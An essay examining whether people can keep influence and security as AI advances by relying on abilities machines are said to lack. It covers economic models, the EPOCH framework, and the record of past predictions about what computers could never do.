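# Can Human Standing Rest on Abilities Machines Are Said to Lack?

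## What does a plan for human standing have to secure?

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what could keep people influential and secure if machines come to do most of the work. Most of their answers extend one of two kinds of security that people already have. The first comes from being needed. A technician who is the only person able to keep an ageing power station running is paid well and listened to when she complains, because her employer cannot replace her. The second comes from legal entitlement. A retired bus driver receives a state pension every month because the law entitles him to it, and he would still receive it if he could no longer drive.

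The technician's position ends when a machine can run the station, and the driver's ends if parliament repeals the pension or the state stops paying it. Plans for people's place in a world of advanced AI have one of these weaknesses, and sometimes both.

### Influence, resources and recognised status

Human standing has three parts: lasting influence over collective decisions, a secure claim on resources, and recognised status as beings whose interests count. People in a prosperous democracy usually have all three, but it is often possible to have one without the others. A ten-year-old heir to a fortune has resources and status, but no vote and no control over the trust. A voter who would be evicted after one missed wage has a small say in collective decisions but no economic security. Cruelty laws give a dog's interests some weight, though the dog has no property or influence over collective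 decisions.

With AI, the worry is that people will have wealth but no say. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They also describe a milder condition, relative disempowerment, in which people earn almost nothing from work but live comfortably on dividends, redistribution or a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. Living standards need not fall, but people no longer choose what the economy is for.

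Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. For real influence, they sensibly require that people have the practical ability to shape a machine's objectives, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements under which it runs, but not that they supervise its every action. By that standard, a city council that hands its traffic lights to an AI has lost nothing as long as it can take them back without bringing the city to a standstill. If it can't, it has lost some real influence, whatever powers it holds on paper.

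A plan for human standing may have to protect some rights directly, because money cannot always make up for losing them. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics holds that, under standard assumptions, markets can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. On that view, policymakers can address fairness through transfers and otherwise leave the economy alone. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) extends the framework so that a person's welfare includes rights of autonomy as well as goods. Where a transfer of wealth cannot substitute for one of those rights, prices and payments are no longer enough, and the system has to keep track of the right itself. The mathematics cannot settle which real-world rights are of that kind, but the vote is a good candidate, since democracies forbid people to sell it.

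A plan also has to address whose standing it secures. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 to 1 for humanity's effective influence, and they concede that it leaves open how that influence is spread among people. If a few hundred shareholders direct every important AI system, humans are in charge, but nearly everyone alive has no say. A plan with that result has not secured human standing in any sense most people would care about.

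### Two kinds of plan, and the role of leverage

A capacity-based plan secures human standing through something people can do and machines supposedly cannot. The technician's situation is a small-scale example. An entitlement-based plan secures it through rights, institutional rules or ownership, regardless of what people can do. The pensioner and anyone who owns shares already live under plans of this kind.

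Some cases are easy to mistake for the other kind. Suppose a hospital must have a human doctor sign every diagnosis, and the doctor is highly skilled. If the software is already more accurate than she is, the rule protects her job, even though her skill seems to, so she is in the same position as the pensioner.

Capacity-based plans work through leverage, the power to obtain something by withholding what others need. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) traced one party's power to the other's dependence. Leverage therefore depends on how badly the other side wants what you have and whether it can get the same thing elsewhere. A strike works when the employer badly needs the work done and has nobody else to do it. AI threatens leverage mainly by giving the other side another way to get what it needs.

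Human standing can be fragile when it depends on knowledge that AI systems lack. For example, firms now want to record what their best employees know and build it into AI systems. The Harvard Business School AI Institute warns that the employees with the most valuable expertise may also be the most aware of what they stand to lose, and may withhold that expertise. This gives them real leverage, but they can use it only once, because the firm needs them less after it has their knowledge.

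Entitlement-based plans try to secure human standing without relying on leverage. It is unclear whether they can, because someone must keep enforcing a pension law, for example, after the pensioners have nothing left to withhold.

### AGI, capital and the labour share

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the main definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into five families by what each counts as an achievement, such as performance on tasks, a profile of mental abilities, or efficiency in learning new skills. The same system can be AGI under one definition but not under another. Under the economic definition, AGI is AI that can do all the economically valuable work that people do. This is the definition that bears on human standing, because it concerns whether anyone still needs people.

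The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes what AGI makes feasible from what people will find worth doing. AGI may be able to do a job but need so much computing power that hiring a person is cheaper. So people could still have jobs after AGI arrives.

Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop, an example from Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 percent of income. Trammell explains that they have not received more because capital has needed workers to use it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital makes each piece of it less valuable and makes workers more valuable. This would no longer hold if machines could operate without workers. Owners could keep adding machines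 without running short of labour, and Trammell argues that the owners' share would then rise towards the whole of income.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work; owners of capital and land receive the rest. Statisticians measure it in several ways. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers in the non-farm business sector received 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6 percent for the third quarter, but that is employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income, so the two figures don't show a three-point drop in three months.

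AI does not appear to be the original cause of the record low in the US labor share of national income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Barr, of the Federal Reserve, said that the share held between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That is two decades before the present generation of AI.

As of December 2026, the leading AI systems write software and prose, analyse evidence, give advice, and work through long tasks with little supervision. They match or beat skilled people at much of this, but they still fail at some of it and do not do all economically valuable work. People now use them every day for jobs that call for judgment, imagination or tact, which are the qualities that capacity-based plans tend to rely on.

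### The capacity-based argument in four steps

The everyday version of the argument is familiar. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, a study of how people argue about AI risk, records 17 speakers who reason that AI will take over routine tasks and free humans for creative, meaningful or judgment-heavy work. As recorded, that line of reasoning ends with people doing better work. A plan for human standing has to go further, and its full argument runs like this:

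1. People have some ability, X.
2. Machines lack X and will go on lacking it.
3. Others need or value X.
4. Therefore the people who have X keep their influence.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one is often no evidence at all for the next.

*People have X.* This has to be true of typical people. A handful of brilliant judges or novelists shows that humans can have an ability, but not that a typical person has enough of it to live on. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how this could go wrong in the checking of AI output. As AI systems improve, catching their mistakes takes more skill, and the value of that work flows to an ever smaller group of "global super-experts". Almost nobody would then have X, even though it would still be a human ability. The plan therefore needs evidence of how X is distributed in the population, which comparisons between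 AI and the best human performers leave out.

*Machines lack X and will go on lacking it.* This is two claims, and people often defend the second with evidence for the first. Researchers can test whether machines lack X now by giving people and machines the same task and having judges score the results without knowing which is which, but such results go out of date quickly. The claim that machines will go on lacking X is a forecast, and it has to be supported by either a trend or a reason why no machine could ever have the ability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the long-term defensibility of the remaining human advantages "precarious", but this judgment is drawn from economic theory and carries less weight than a measured trend would.

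*Others need or value X.* Being unique does not make an ability valuable to others. Only a person can remember her own childhood, for example, but hardly anyone will pay her for it. The best evidence of whether others need or value X is what people buy and whom they hire, and at what price, when a machine alternative is also available. Surveys are weaker evidence because respondents do not have to spend money on the option they say they prefer.

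*Therefore the people who have X keep their influence.* This step in the argument usually gets the least attention, though it needs the most. Being needed gives people leverage only if they are free to withhold their work and able to act together. Enslaved artisans had skills their owners prized, but the owners kept the proceeds.

Even free workers may earn less from their skill than they hoped. In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI and ever-growing computing power, people may always do some of the work, but their wages are capped because nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job. Average wages end up higher than before AGI, yet labour's share of income falls towards zero because total income grows with computing power and wages do not. The model covers only income, so whether workers would keep political influence remains a separate question.

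### "Cannot", "will not accept" and "may not"

When someone says that a job is safe from AI, they may be making any of three different claims: that machines cannot do it, that people will not accept it from machines, or that a rule forbids machines from doing it.

Restrepo's notation makes "cannot" precise. For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where X is now the quantity of work, L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work. "Machines cannot" means that α is infinite: no amount of computing power will do. If α is merely enormous, machines can do the work, but it costs too much. The two look the same from outside, since in both cases a human has the job, and neither tells us how long the human will keep it. Better algorithms can bring an infinite α down to a finite one,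 while some work with a finite α may stay with people for good because they do it more cheaply. What a finite α does do is cap the wage, at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work. This is a premise of his model, and someone who holds a capacity-based plan should say which kind of work breaks it.

Restrepo thinks his notation can also handle work where people want a human. He argues that enough computing power can make up for any shortfall in "human touch", so a shortfall just means a higher α. He asks whether anyone would really insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless machine that matched the best therapists in the world and knew each patient perfectly.

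Quite a few Americans say they would object to automating some jobs even if AI did them better than people. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it is and then with an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that support for automation rose from 30 to 58 percent of occupations when respondents imagined the better AI, so much of the resistance was about performance. Resistance did not fall for a small group of jobs that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists. The study's abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), calls such objections "principle-based" and says they persist regardless of capability.

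If that is right, no finite α captures these jobs, and Restrepo chose nearly the worst possible example. But he is guessing about behaviour, and the survey recorded opinions about a machine nobody had used. To learn what people will do when the human therapist has a four-month waiting list and the machine is available tonight, we would have to observe their actual choices over years.

"Machines may not" is a claim about rules, and the evidence for it is in statutes, contracts and enforcement records. It does not depend on how good the machine is or what customers prefer. A plan that relies on such rules is entitlement-based, even when its supporters talk about irreplaceable human skill.

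The difference shows when the machines improve. A hospital that employs radiologists because software misses tumours has no reason to keep them once the software stops missing tumours. If patients insist on a human, the hospital will keep some radiologists for as long as patients do. If the law requires a human signature, the hospital will employ only as many radiologists as it needs to sign the forms, and it will start lobbying to change the law.

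## Which human abilities are said to be irreplaceable, and why?

The capacity-based argument needs a human ability that machines lack and a reason to expect that they will continue to lack it. Writers have proposed empathy, creativity, leadership, judgment, and the ability to decide what is worth doing.

People who call a human ability irreplaceable make two sorts of claim. A performance claim is that a machine cannot produce results as good as a person's. A process claim is that a machine's result, however good, lacks something because of how or by whom it was made. For example, someone who thinks no program could write a condolence letter that comforts a widow is making a performance claim, which would be refuted if a program's letter did comfort one. Someone who thinks a program cannot condole, because it has never lost anybody and isn't sorry, is making a process claim, which a better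 letter would not refute.

### Five capabilities and five limits

In *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), of MIT's Sloan School of Management, ask which capabilities AI will "never be able to substitute", whereas most research on AI and jobs is about what today's technology can take over. Their answer is EPOCH, an acronym for empathy, presence (being there in person and having connections with people), opinion (including moral judgment), creativity, and hope (including having a vision and leading others towards it).

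The argument that some human abilities can never be replaced starts from mathematics. Loaiza and Rigobon describe every modern AI model as a universal approximator, a system that imitates a complicated process by combining many simple functions. They argue that such a system has trouble when it has little data, when it must extrapolate far beyond that data, when several outcomes would be acceptable, when the goal is a relationship rather than a recommendation, and when a decision rests more on someone's beliefs than on observed frequencies.

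Loaiza and Rigobon give the example of a choice between two applicants to MIT. The first has a grade average of 4.2 and went to private school and summer camps at Harvard. The second has a 4.1, works on weekends, and was raised by a single mother with two jobs. A person who believes in equal opportunity may still pick the second applicant despite his lower grades. Loaiza and Rigobon think extra information would not lead a machine to do the same, because there have been too few applicants like him to learn from.

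The mathematics supports a weaker claim than this. The universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as you like over a bounded range of inputs. It doesn't cover inputs outside that range or specify how many examples the network needs, but this doesn't prove that the network will fail on unfamiliar cases. How a system handles such a case depends on its design and on what else it has learned, and the same is true of an admissions officer who has met very few teenagers from inner Chicago. The university can also easily pass on the officer's preference by putting it in the machine's instructions.

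The pair sometimes make a weaker claim. *The EPOCH of AI*, the 2024 paper that introduced their framework, says that AI "at least so far" cannot create a vision, as quoted in *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other in the Workplace* (2025). An MIT Sloan press release (2025) uses both strong and weak wording, referring within two lines to capabilities that AI "cannot recreate" and capabilities that it "struggles to replicate". A lasting plan for human standing needs a claim close to "never", because machines may later master what they struggle with today.

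*How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other in the Workplace* quotes the pair's definition of a capability as a "combination of individual skills and societal institutions". This definition adds a complication, because it means that part of what makes a judge good at judging lies outside the judge, in rules of evidence, appeals and the threat of removal. The pair also give unresolved accountability as a reason to prefer people for ethical decisions. That is a fair point about courts and hospitals today, but legislatures decide who is accountable and could change that.

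### EPOCH and the employment figures

According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings*, the researchers also applied the framework to O*NET, a US government database of about 19,000 work tasks in some 950 occupations. The task descriptions are so specific to each occupation that similar tasks are hard to spot, so the researchers grouped the tasks into 750 clusters. One cluster, for instance, covers building sales websites, whatever the worker's job title.

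They gave each cluster three scores: its risk of automation, its potential for augmentation (how much AI could make workers more productive), and an EPOCH score for how much it draws on the five capabilities. Then they compared the scores with the change in US employment from 2016 to 2024.

All five EPOCH capabilities were associated with employment growth, hope most strongly and opinion second. *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that tasks new to the database in 2024 had higher EPOCH scores than existing ones, and that workers did high-scoring tasks more often than before.

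High automation risk and high potential for augmentation were both associated with job losses. The second finding casts doubt on the common advice to look for work that AI will "augment". MIT Sloan explains that a firm whose staff get more done can raise its output without hiring.

In the May 2026 slides *The EPOCH of AI*, Rigobon (2026) describes all the effects on employment growth as positive and statistically significant but does not give their sizes. Significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation. A high score could still have gone with half a percent more jobs or with twenty percent more, which would be very different findings for anyone choosing a career.

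The pair rightly call their regressions "non-causal". Loaiza points out that rich economies employ many senior managers, whose work scores high. Firms may have added managers, and hospitals nurses, for reasons unrelated to what software can do. Journalists have been less careful; according to MIT News, ABC News reported that workplace technology "heightened the need" for critical and empathetic workers. Loaiza herself said there that very human-intensive jobs are "probably more robust".

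The period the figures cover is also a problem, because most of the growth in these occupations came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Until then, machines were mostly bad at tasks like drafting a strategy or talking to a distressed customer.

The employment data also cannot show that machines lack the five capabilities, because the score assumes they do. The researchers drew their list from the statistical limits and from interviews with experts, and did not test people and machines on the same tasks. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the metric depends on a good comparison of AI and human capabilities, and that nobody has one yet. The list in Rigobon's slides supports his objection, because under "opinion" it includes critical thinking, causal reasoning and synthesis, which people now ask of AI systems every day.

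In *Becoming The Man Without Qualities*, Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026) study the same database, O*NET, without deciding in advance which abilities are safe. They include every ability, skill and field of knowledge it covers from 2011 to 2025. One of their two measures tracks AI's progress on each of these capabilities by matching the capability's description to those of 383 AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Within an occupation, the job came to demand more proficiency in the capabilities most exposed to AI. The more exposed occupations also came to need a narrower range of capabilities overall.

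Jobs seem to have required more of people in the areas where AI was advancing, which doesn't look much like workers moving to the things machines can't do. But these are correlations, and matching by similar wording is a rough method.

Despite this, Dean and Singhal (2026), in *Beyond the Screen*, want to rebuild medical training around EPOCH so that physicians "remain indispensable". Trainee doctors would leave billing records to AI and take back suicide screening, smoking advice and bedside teaching. This may well produce better doctors. But Dean and Singhal present the EPOCH score as a measure of how likely a job is to be automated, which is what the separate risk score measures. They also cite data suggesting that empathy declines as medical trainees advance, so the profession may be short of the empathy it plans to rely on.

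Rigobon softens the original argument somewhat in his slides. The "O" is now "Openness" on one slide but still "Opinion" on another, and he adds that the capabilities are human but not "necessarily universally good" (a swindler needs emotional intelligence). More importantly, he now lists a partial machine counterpart beside each of the five limits.

| Where AI struggles | Machine counterpart, according to Rigobon |
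|---|---|
| Few data | Inductive bias, meaning assumptions that shape what a system learns from its data |
| Extrapolation | Robust optimisation, with constraints from outside and a range known in advance |
| Several justifiable outcomes | Alignment training, imposed from outside |
| Relationships | Programs that learn by interacting with one another; these can simulate the problem, but most solutions need human input |
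| Subjective beliefs | Filtering the data beforehand, or keeping a person in the loop |

He marks three of the five as "externally imposed". On this view, machines can partly achieve them if people supply the aims and limits. This is easier to defend than "never", and it leaves people to decide what the machine is for.

### Deciding what is worth doing

In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Vaughn Tan, who writes about strategy and uncertainty, argued that only humans make meaning. He uses "making meaning" in a narrow sense, to refer to deciding or recognising that a thing, an action or an idea has value and so is worth pursuing. Choosing a soft omelette over scrambled eggs counts, and so does spending billions on a new kind of touchscreen.

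An image generator can produce a convincing panda on a bicycle. According to Tan, people supplied everything that gives the picture meaning: the captions on the training photographs, the prompt, and the developers' view of which patterns were worth finding. A person, by contrast, can look at what everyone has done before and decide that something else is worth doing, as opponents of racial segregation in the American South did.

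This is mostly a claim about process, since Tan accepts that the outputs are often hard to tell from human work. He also limits it more carefully than many who make similar arguments, saying only that machines cannot make meaning "for now". He doubts that any magic ingredient separates brains from computers, and he allows that future machines may make meaning too. People would then want a new definition of being human, which he welcomes because he thinks the definition should be an aspiration that keeps changing.

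That ideal is attractive, but it has an obvious flaw as a plan for human standing, because a definition that changes whenever machines catch up can never turn out false and can't guarantee anyone a living. Tan also says bluntly that much paid work involves no meaning-making. He thinks machines should do the work of a junior designer who mocks up one shirt in 35 colours or a new lawyer who pastes standard clauses into contracts. If he is right, his argument protects only part of what people are now paid for.

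Making meaning need not be a job. *Don't Write Off Human Labor Yet* allows that AI may eventually do the work of producing a meal, a film, a smartphone or national defence, given a specification and a way to check the output. Somebody still has to want the meal, but a diner who orders an omelette already does that as a paying customer.

### Prediction, reckoning and judgment

Economists have a more modest argument for human judgment. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) starts from Steve Jobs's description of computers as tools that let people "dramatically leverage their capabilities". Their earlier book *Prediction Machines* (2018) applied the idea to AI, which it treats as a fall in the price of prediction. Prediction here means using information you have to fill in information you don't. When something gets cheaper, whatever people use alongside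 it becomes more valuable. People use judgment alongside prediction, so cheaper prediction makes it more valuable to be able to judge how much each possible outcome matters.

Suppose a bank must approve or decline card payments. A fraud costs it $200, and declining an honest customer costs between $100 and $150 in lost goodwill. If the bank knows only that 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, approving a payment costs $2 on average and declining it costs at least $99. The bank therefore approves everything and has no reason to estimate the goodwill figure more exactly. Now suppose software can identify payments with a 40 percent chance of fraud. Approving one of those costs $80 on average, while declining it costs $60 if goodwill is worth $100 and $90 if it is worth $150. The right decision now depends on the goodwill figure, so better prediction has given the bank a reason to use judgment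 to estimate it more exactly.

The 2025 paper narrows the claim. In its model, better tools always raise the value of skill at spotting opportunities to start or improve something, but they may not raise the value of skill at knowing which action pays off in a given situation.

Goldfarb applies similar reasoning to whole jobs in the interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*. He draws on the O-ring theory of production, which covers work in which one bad step can ruin the whole. If the tasks in a job depend on each other like this, automating one may make the rest more valuable. Workers can then shift their attention to what machines cannot yet do, though the benefit lasts only as long as the job still has tasks that machines cannot do.

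All this describes how machines perform at a particular stage, and it contains no reason why a machine could not judge as well. If the bank keeps a record of how its managers weighed the offence to thousands of customers, software can learn to predict the managers' judgments too.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished judgment from reckoning, the calculation and pattern-finding at which computers excel. To have judgment, in his view, someone must be committed to understanding the world correctly, take responsibility for the result, and care how things turn out. A doctor with judgment knows that a chart can misdescribe a patient, so when the two seem to disagree, she examines the patient. Smith argued that neither machine learning nor any successor proposed at the time would lead to this kind of judgment, but he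 did not claim that only humans could ever have it.

Smith makes both kinds of claim. He says a reckoning system doesn't care about the patient, which is a process claim. He also feared that people would give such systems work that needs judgment, with bad results, which is a prediction about performance that hospitals and researchers can check.

Joseph Weizenbaum had gone further four decades earlier. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists looked forward to automated therapy, which appalled him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that a computer's understanding must stay alien to human concerns, because it has no human body and has not lived a human life. But he did not want his whole case to depend on that difference.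 He also held that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they can, including standing in for human respect, understanding and love. He thought it obscene even to ask, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy had, what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

Weizenbaum also offered a weaker rule that, since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. That rule would stop applying once somebody made a wise computer. His stronger rule would still apply, but it would no longer depend on any human ability. It requires laws and professions to keep certain roles for people, so it belongs with the entitlement-based plans and, like them, needs someone to enforce it.

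### Who would pay for the missing ingredient?

No test result can refute a claim that is purely about process. On Smith's account, a machine could decide ten thousand custody cases better than any judge without having judged any of them. But the claim alone gives an employer or a government that wants only the result no reason to keep a person on. Anyone who relies on it has to explain why people would pay, or hand over power, to get what machines are said to lack.

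Loaiza and Rigobon try to explain why trust would be irreplaceable, which they say is "not about the answer, but about the process". They imagine a search engine that diagnoses you with an aggressive bone cancer and recommends amputating your arm. Most people would see a doctor, have a hundred tests, and get a second opinion before agreeing to the operation, even if the search engine was right.

The story, though persuasive, changes too many things at once to isolate the value of a human. The patient who sees two doctors ends up with a hundred test results that the search engine never had, so he has much better grounds for believing the diagnosis. He also has someone to sue. A fair comparison would give the machine the same test results, record of accuracy and legal liability, and then see whether people still chose the doctor. Some surely would, but the thought experiment doesn't show how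 many, or at what extra cost.

Another defence is that a human quality such as care eventually improves the results. A nurse who cares about her patient may notice a bruise that is on nobody's checklist. This is plausible, but it turns a claim about how the work is done back into a claim about results, which a machine that notices more bruises would refute.

That leaves people who want the ingredient for its own sake. The Harvard survey found that many Americans seem to feel this way about clergy and childcare workers. But the people who would miss the human often don't decide whether to employ one. A prisoner up for parole may care a great deal that someone who can imagine life in a cell is deciding his case. The state, which pays for the parole board, may care mainly about reoffending and cost. The prisoner's preference will not keep a person on the board unless a statute or many voters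 support it.

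## How have earlier lists of human-only skills fared?

Loaiza and Rigobon's five capabilities are a recent example of such a list. Since at least 1950, scientists, philosophers and economists have named things they thought computers would never do, or would not do soon. Most of these claims are now old enough to check.

### Sixteen things no machine would ever do

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Turing (1950) listed sixteen abilities that people said no machine would ever have. He noted that they usually gave no argument for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they knew, which were ugly, did one narrow job and were useless for anything slightly different. He compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the machines' limits to their very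 small memories.

| Ability on Turing's list | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make mistakes | Machines always could, as Turing pointed out |
| Learn from experience; use words properly | Done |
| Do something really new | Done, most clearly in mathematics |
| Make someone fall in love with it | Done; some users of companion chatbots say it has happened to them |
| Be resourceful; have initiative | Largely done; AI agents find their own way round obstacles in long tasks |
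| Behave in as many different ways as a person | Close to done on a computer, far from done with a body |
| Be the subject of its own thought | Done in Turing's modest sense, in which a machine helps to write its own programs; disputed in any fuller sense |
| Be kind; be friendly; have a sense of humour; tell right from wrong | Machines produce the behaviour, and people disagree about whether they have the quality |
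| Be beautiful | A matter of taste |
| Fall in love; enjoy strawberries and cream | Nobody has an agreed test |

Machines now have most of the abilities that an outsider can check. The abilities they are still said to lack mostly concern the process behind the behavior. Turing suspected this in 1950, when he wrote that many of these objections were the argument from consciousness in disguise. Falling in love may therefore still be on the list because machines can't do it, or only because nobody knows how to test whether they can.

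### Skills that nobody could put into rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could capture only two. The other two, which included good chess and everyday language, were out of reach because they relied on human ways of handling information, such as tolerating ambiguity. He argued that significant progress on them would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain.

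This was closer to "not with these machines" than to the "never" people tend to remember. Dreyfus's view of chess was similar. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, a magazine reported in 1966 that he thought no computer could *yet* play a decent game, and he enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. Then a program called MacHack beat Dreyfus, which he admitted "a trifle gracelessly", in the words of The New York Review of Books. He called his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, and the 1992 edition *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

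Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would make little progress with ordinary language. The systems that now handle it are neural networks, which learn from examples. But they run on digital computers, so he was wrong that such computers could not handle ordinary language, unless one counts a neural network as a different sort of computer.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Hofstadter had wrongly assumed that because people need broad understanding to play great chess, a machine would need it too. Anyone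 who argues that a skill is safe from machines because people exercise it with their whole personality makes the same assumption.

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane also reasoned that computers take over work that people can reduce to rules. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. In 2010 Google announced that its self-driving test cars had covered 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. People still do most of the world's driving, but the left turn is no longer a good example of what machines can't do.

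Much of Waymo's software learned from recorded driving, so its engineers did not need a complete rulebook. Turing had addressed the underlying argument 54 years before Levy and Murnane's book. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, "even those arising from traffic lights", but denied that this showed people were not machines.

The other skill in which Levy and Murnane expected people to keep an advantage was complex communication, by which they meant drawing information out of people, explaining it and persuading them of what it implies. Again, they did not say that machines would never do this. Language models now do all of it every day, at least in conversations that don't require physical presence.

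Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford, drew up the most influential list in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Three "engineering bottlenecks" protected the rest: perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. This was a "not yet" claim, but Frey and Osborne still made some confident estimates, including an automation risk of about 4 percent for writers and authors.

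Two of the three bottlenecks had eased by the time the pair published *Generative AI and the Future of Work* in 2023. They accepted that AI could now do many creative tasks and handle much remote social interaction, but they thought it was better at recombining existing work than at breaking new ground, and they expected in-person meetings to keep their value. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so their line between recombining and breaking new ground has already moved. The third bottleneck, perception and manipulation, changed least in the ten years to 2023.

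### Dexterity has held out longest

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match an adult on an intelligence test, or at draughts, far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving about. He argued that evolution had refined seeing and grasping over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not very good at it, which makes it seem harder than it is. He expected the gap to close, with robots of human-level intelligence becoming common within fifty years, or by 2038.

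The gap was still easy to see in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), which had language models control a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. The models had five practice runs at each task and could keep only the notes and code they wrote during them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together loaded only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none loaded any laundry into the washing machine.

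Robots do better in real factories when the job is narrow. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96 percent success rate. At that rate, a robot that handled 1,000 brackets in a shift would get about 40 wrong. DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long the work took.

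Robotic hands with fingers are harder to control than grippers. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, could unscrew a light bulb with a five-fingered hand 92 percent of the time but screw one in only 36 percent of the time. In DeepMind's announcement of that model, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) wrote that her team was still working on the precision and speed needed for human-level dexterity.

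Speed is a serious limit for the general-purpose models too. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had to stop for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. A Yale doctoral student told him the model was "not very useful" at present, though it had shocked people in the field.

The shock makes sense given how quickly robots are improving. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, and then to 43 percent in the three months to November 2026. Playground sells robot evaluations and has an interest in making the field look exciting, but a separate test also found rapid improvement. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese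 report, describes trials by the robotics company XDOF in which the success rate of OpenAI's models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots rose from 19.6 to 41.2 percent in two months. The newer model spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

As of December 2026, people are still faster and more reliable than machines at work done by hand, especially with soft objects and in cluttered rooms. A plumber has good reason to feel safer than a copywriter. It is less clear whether an apprentice plumber does, because the evidence would have to come from the trend in machines' manual skill, which has recently turned against him.

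### What a fair base rate supports

The record of earlier claims about human-only skills is too one-sided to show that machines will eventually master every such skill, as they did chess. A claim that machines will never do something can be proved wrong at any time but never proved right, so any tally of these claims contains only failures and open cases. The tally is skewed further because people forget the sceptics who were right, such as one who said in 1965 that household robots were decades away.

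A claim that machines will never do something is different when it has been proved. Turing had proved that there are questions about computer programs that no given program can answer correctly, and this will hold however good AI becomes. But the proof is not much use for defending human standing because, as Turing pointed out, nobody had proved that the human mind escapes such limits. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued that it does.

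Optimists have been badly wrong as well. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do all the work people do. In the late 1950s, he and Allen Newell had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. Predictions that machines would not master a skill soon have held up much better than predictions that they never would.

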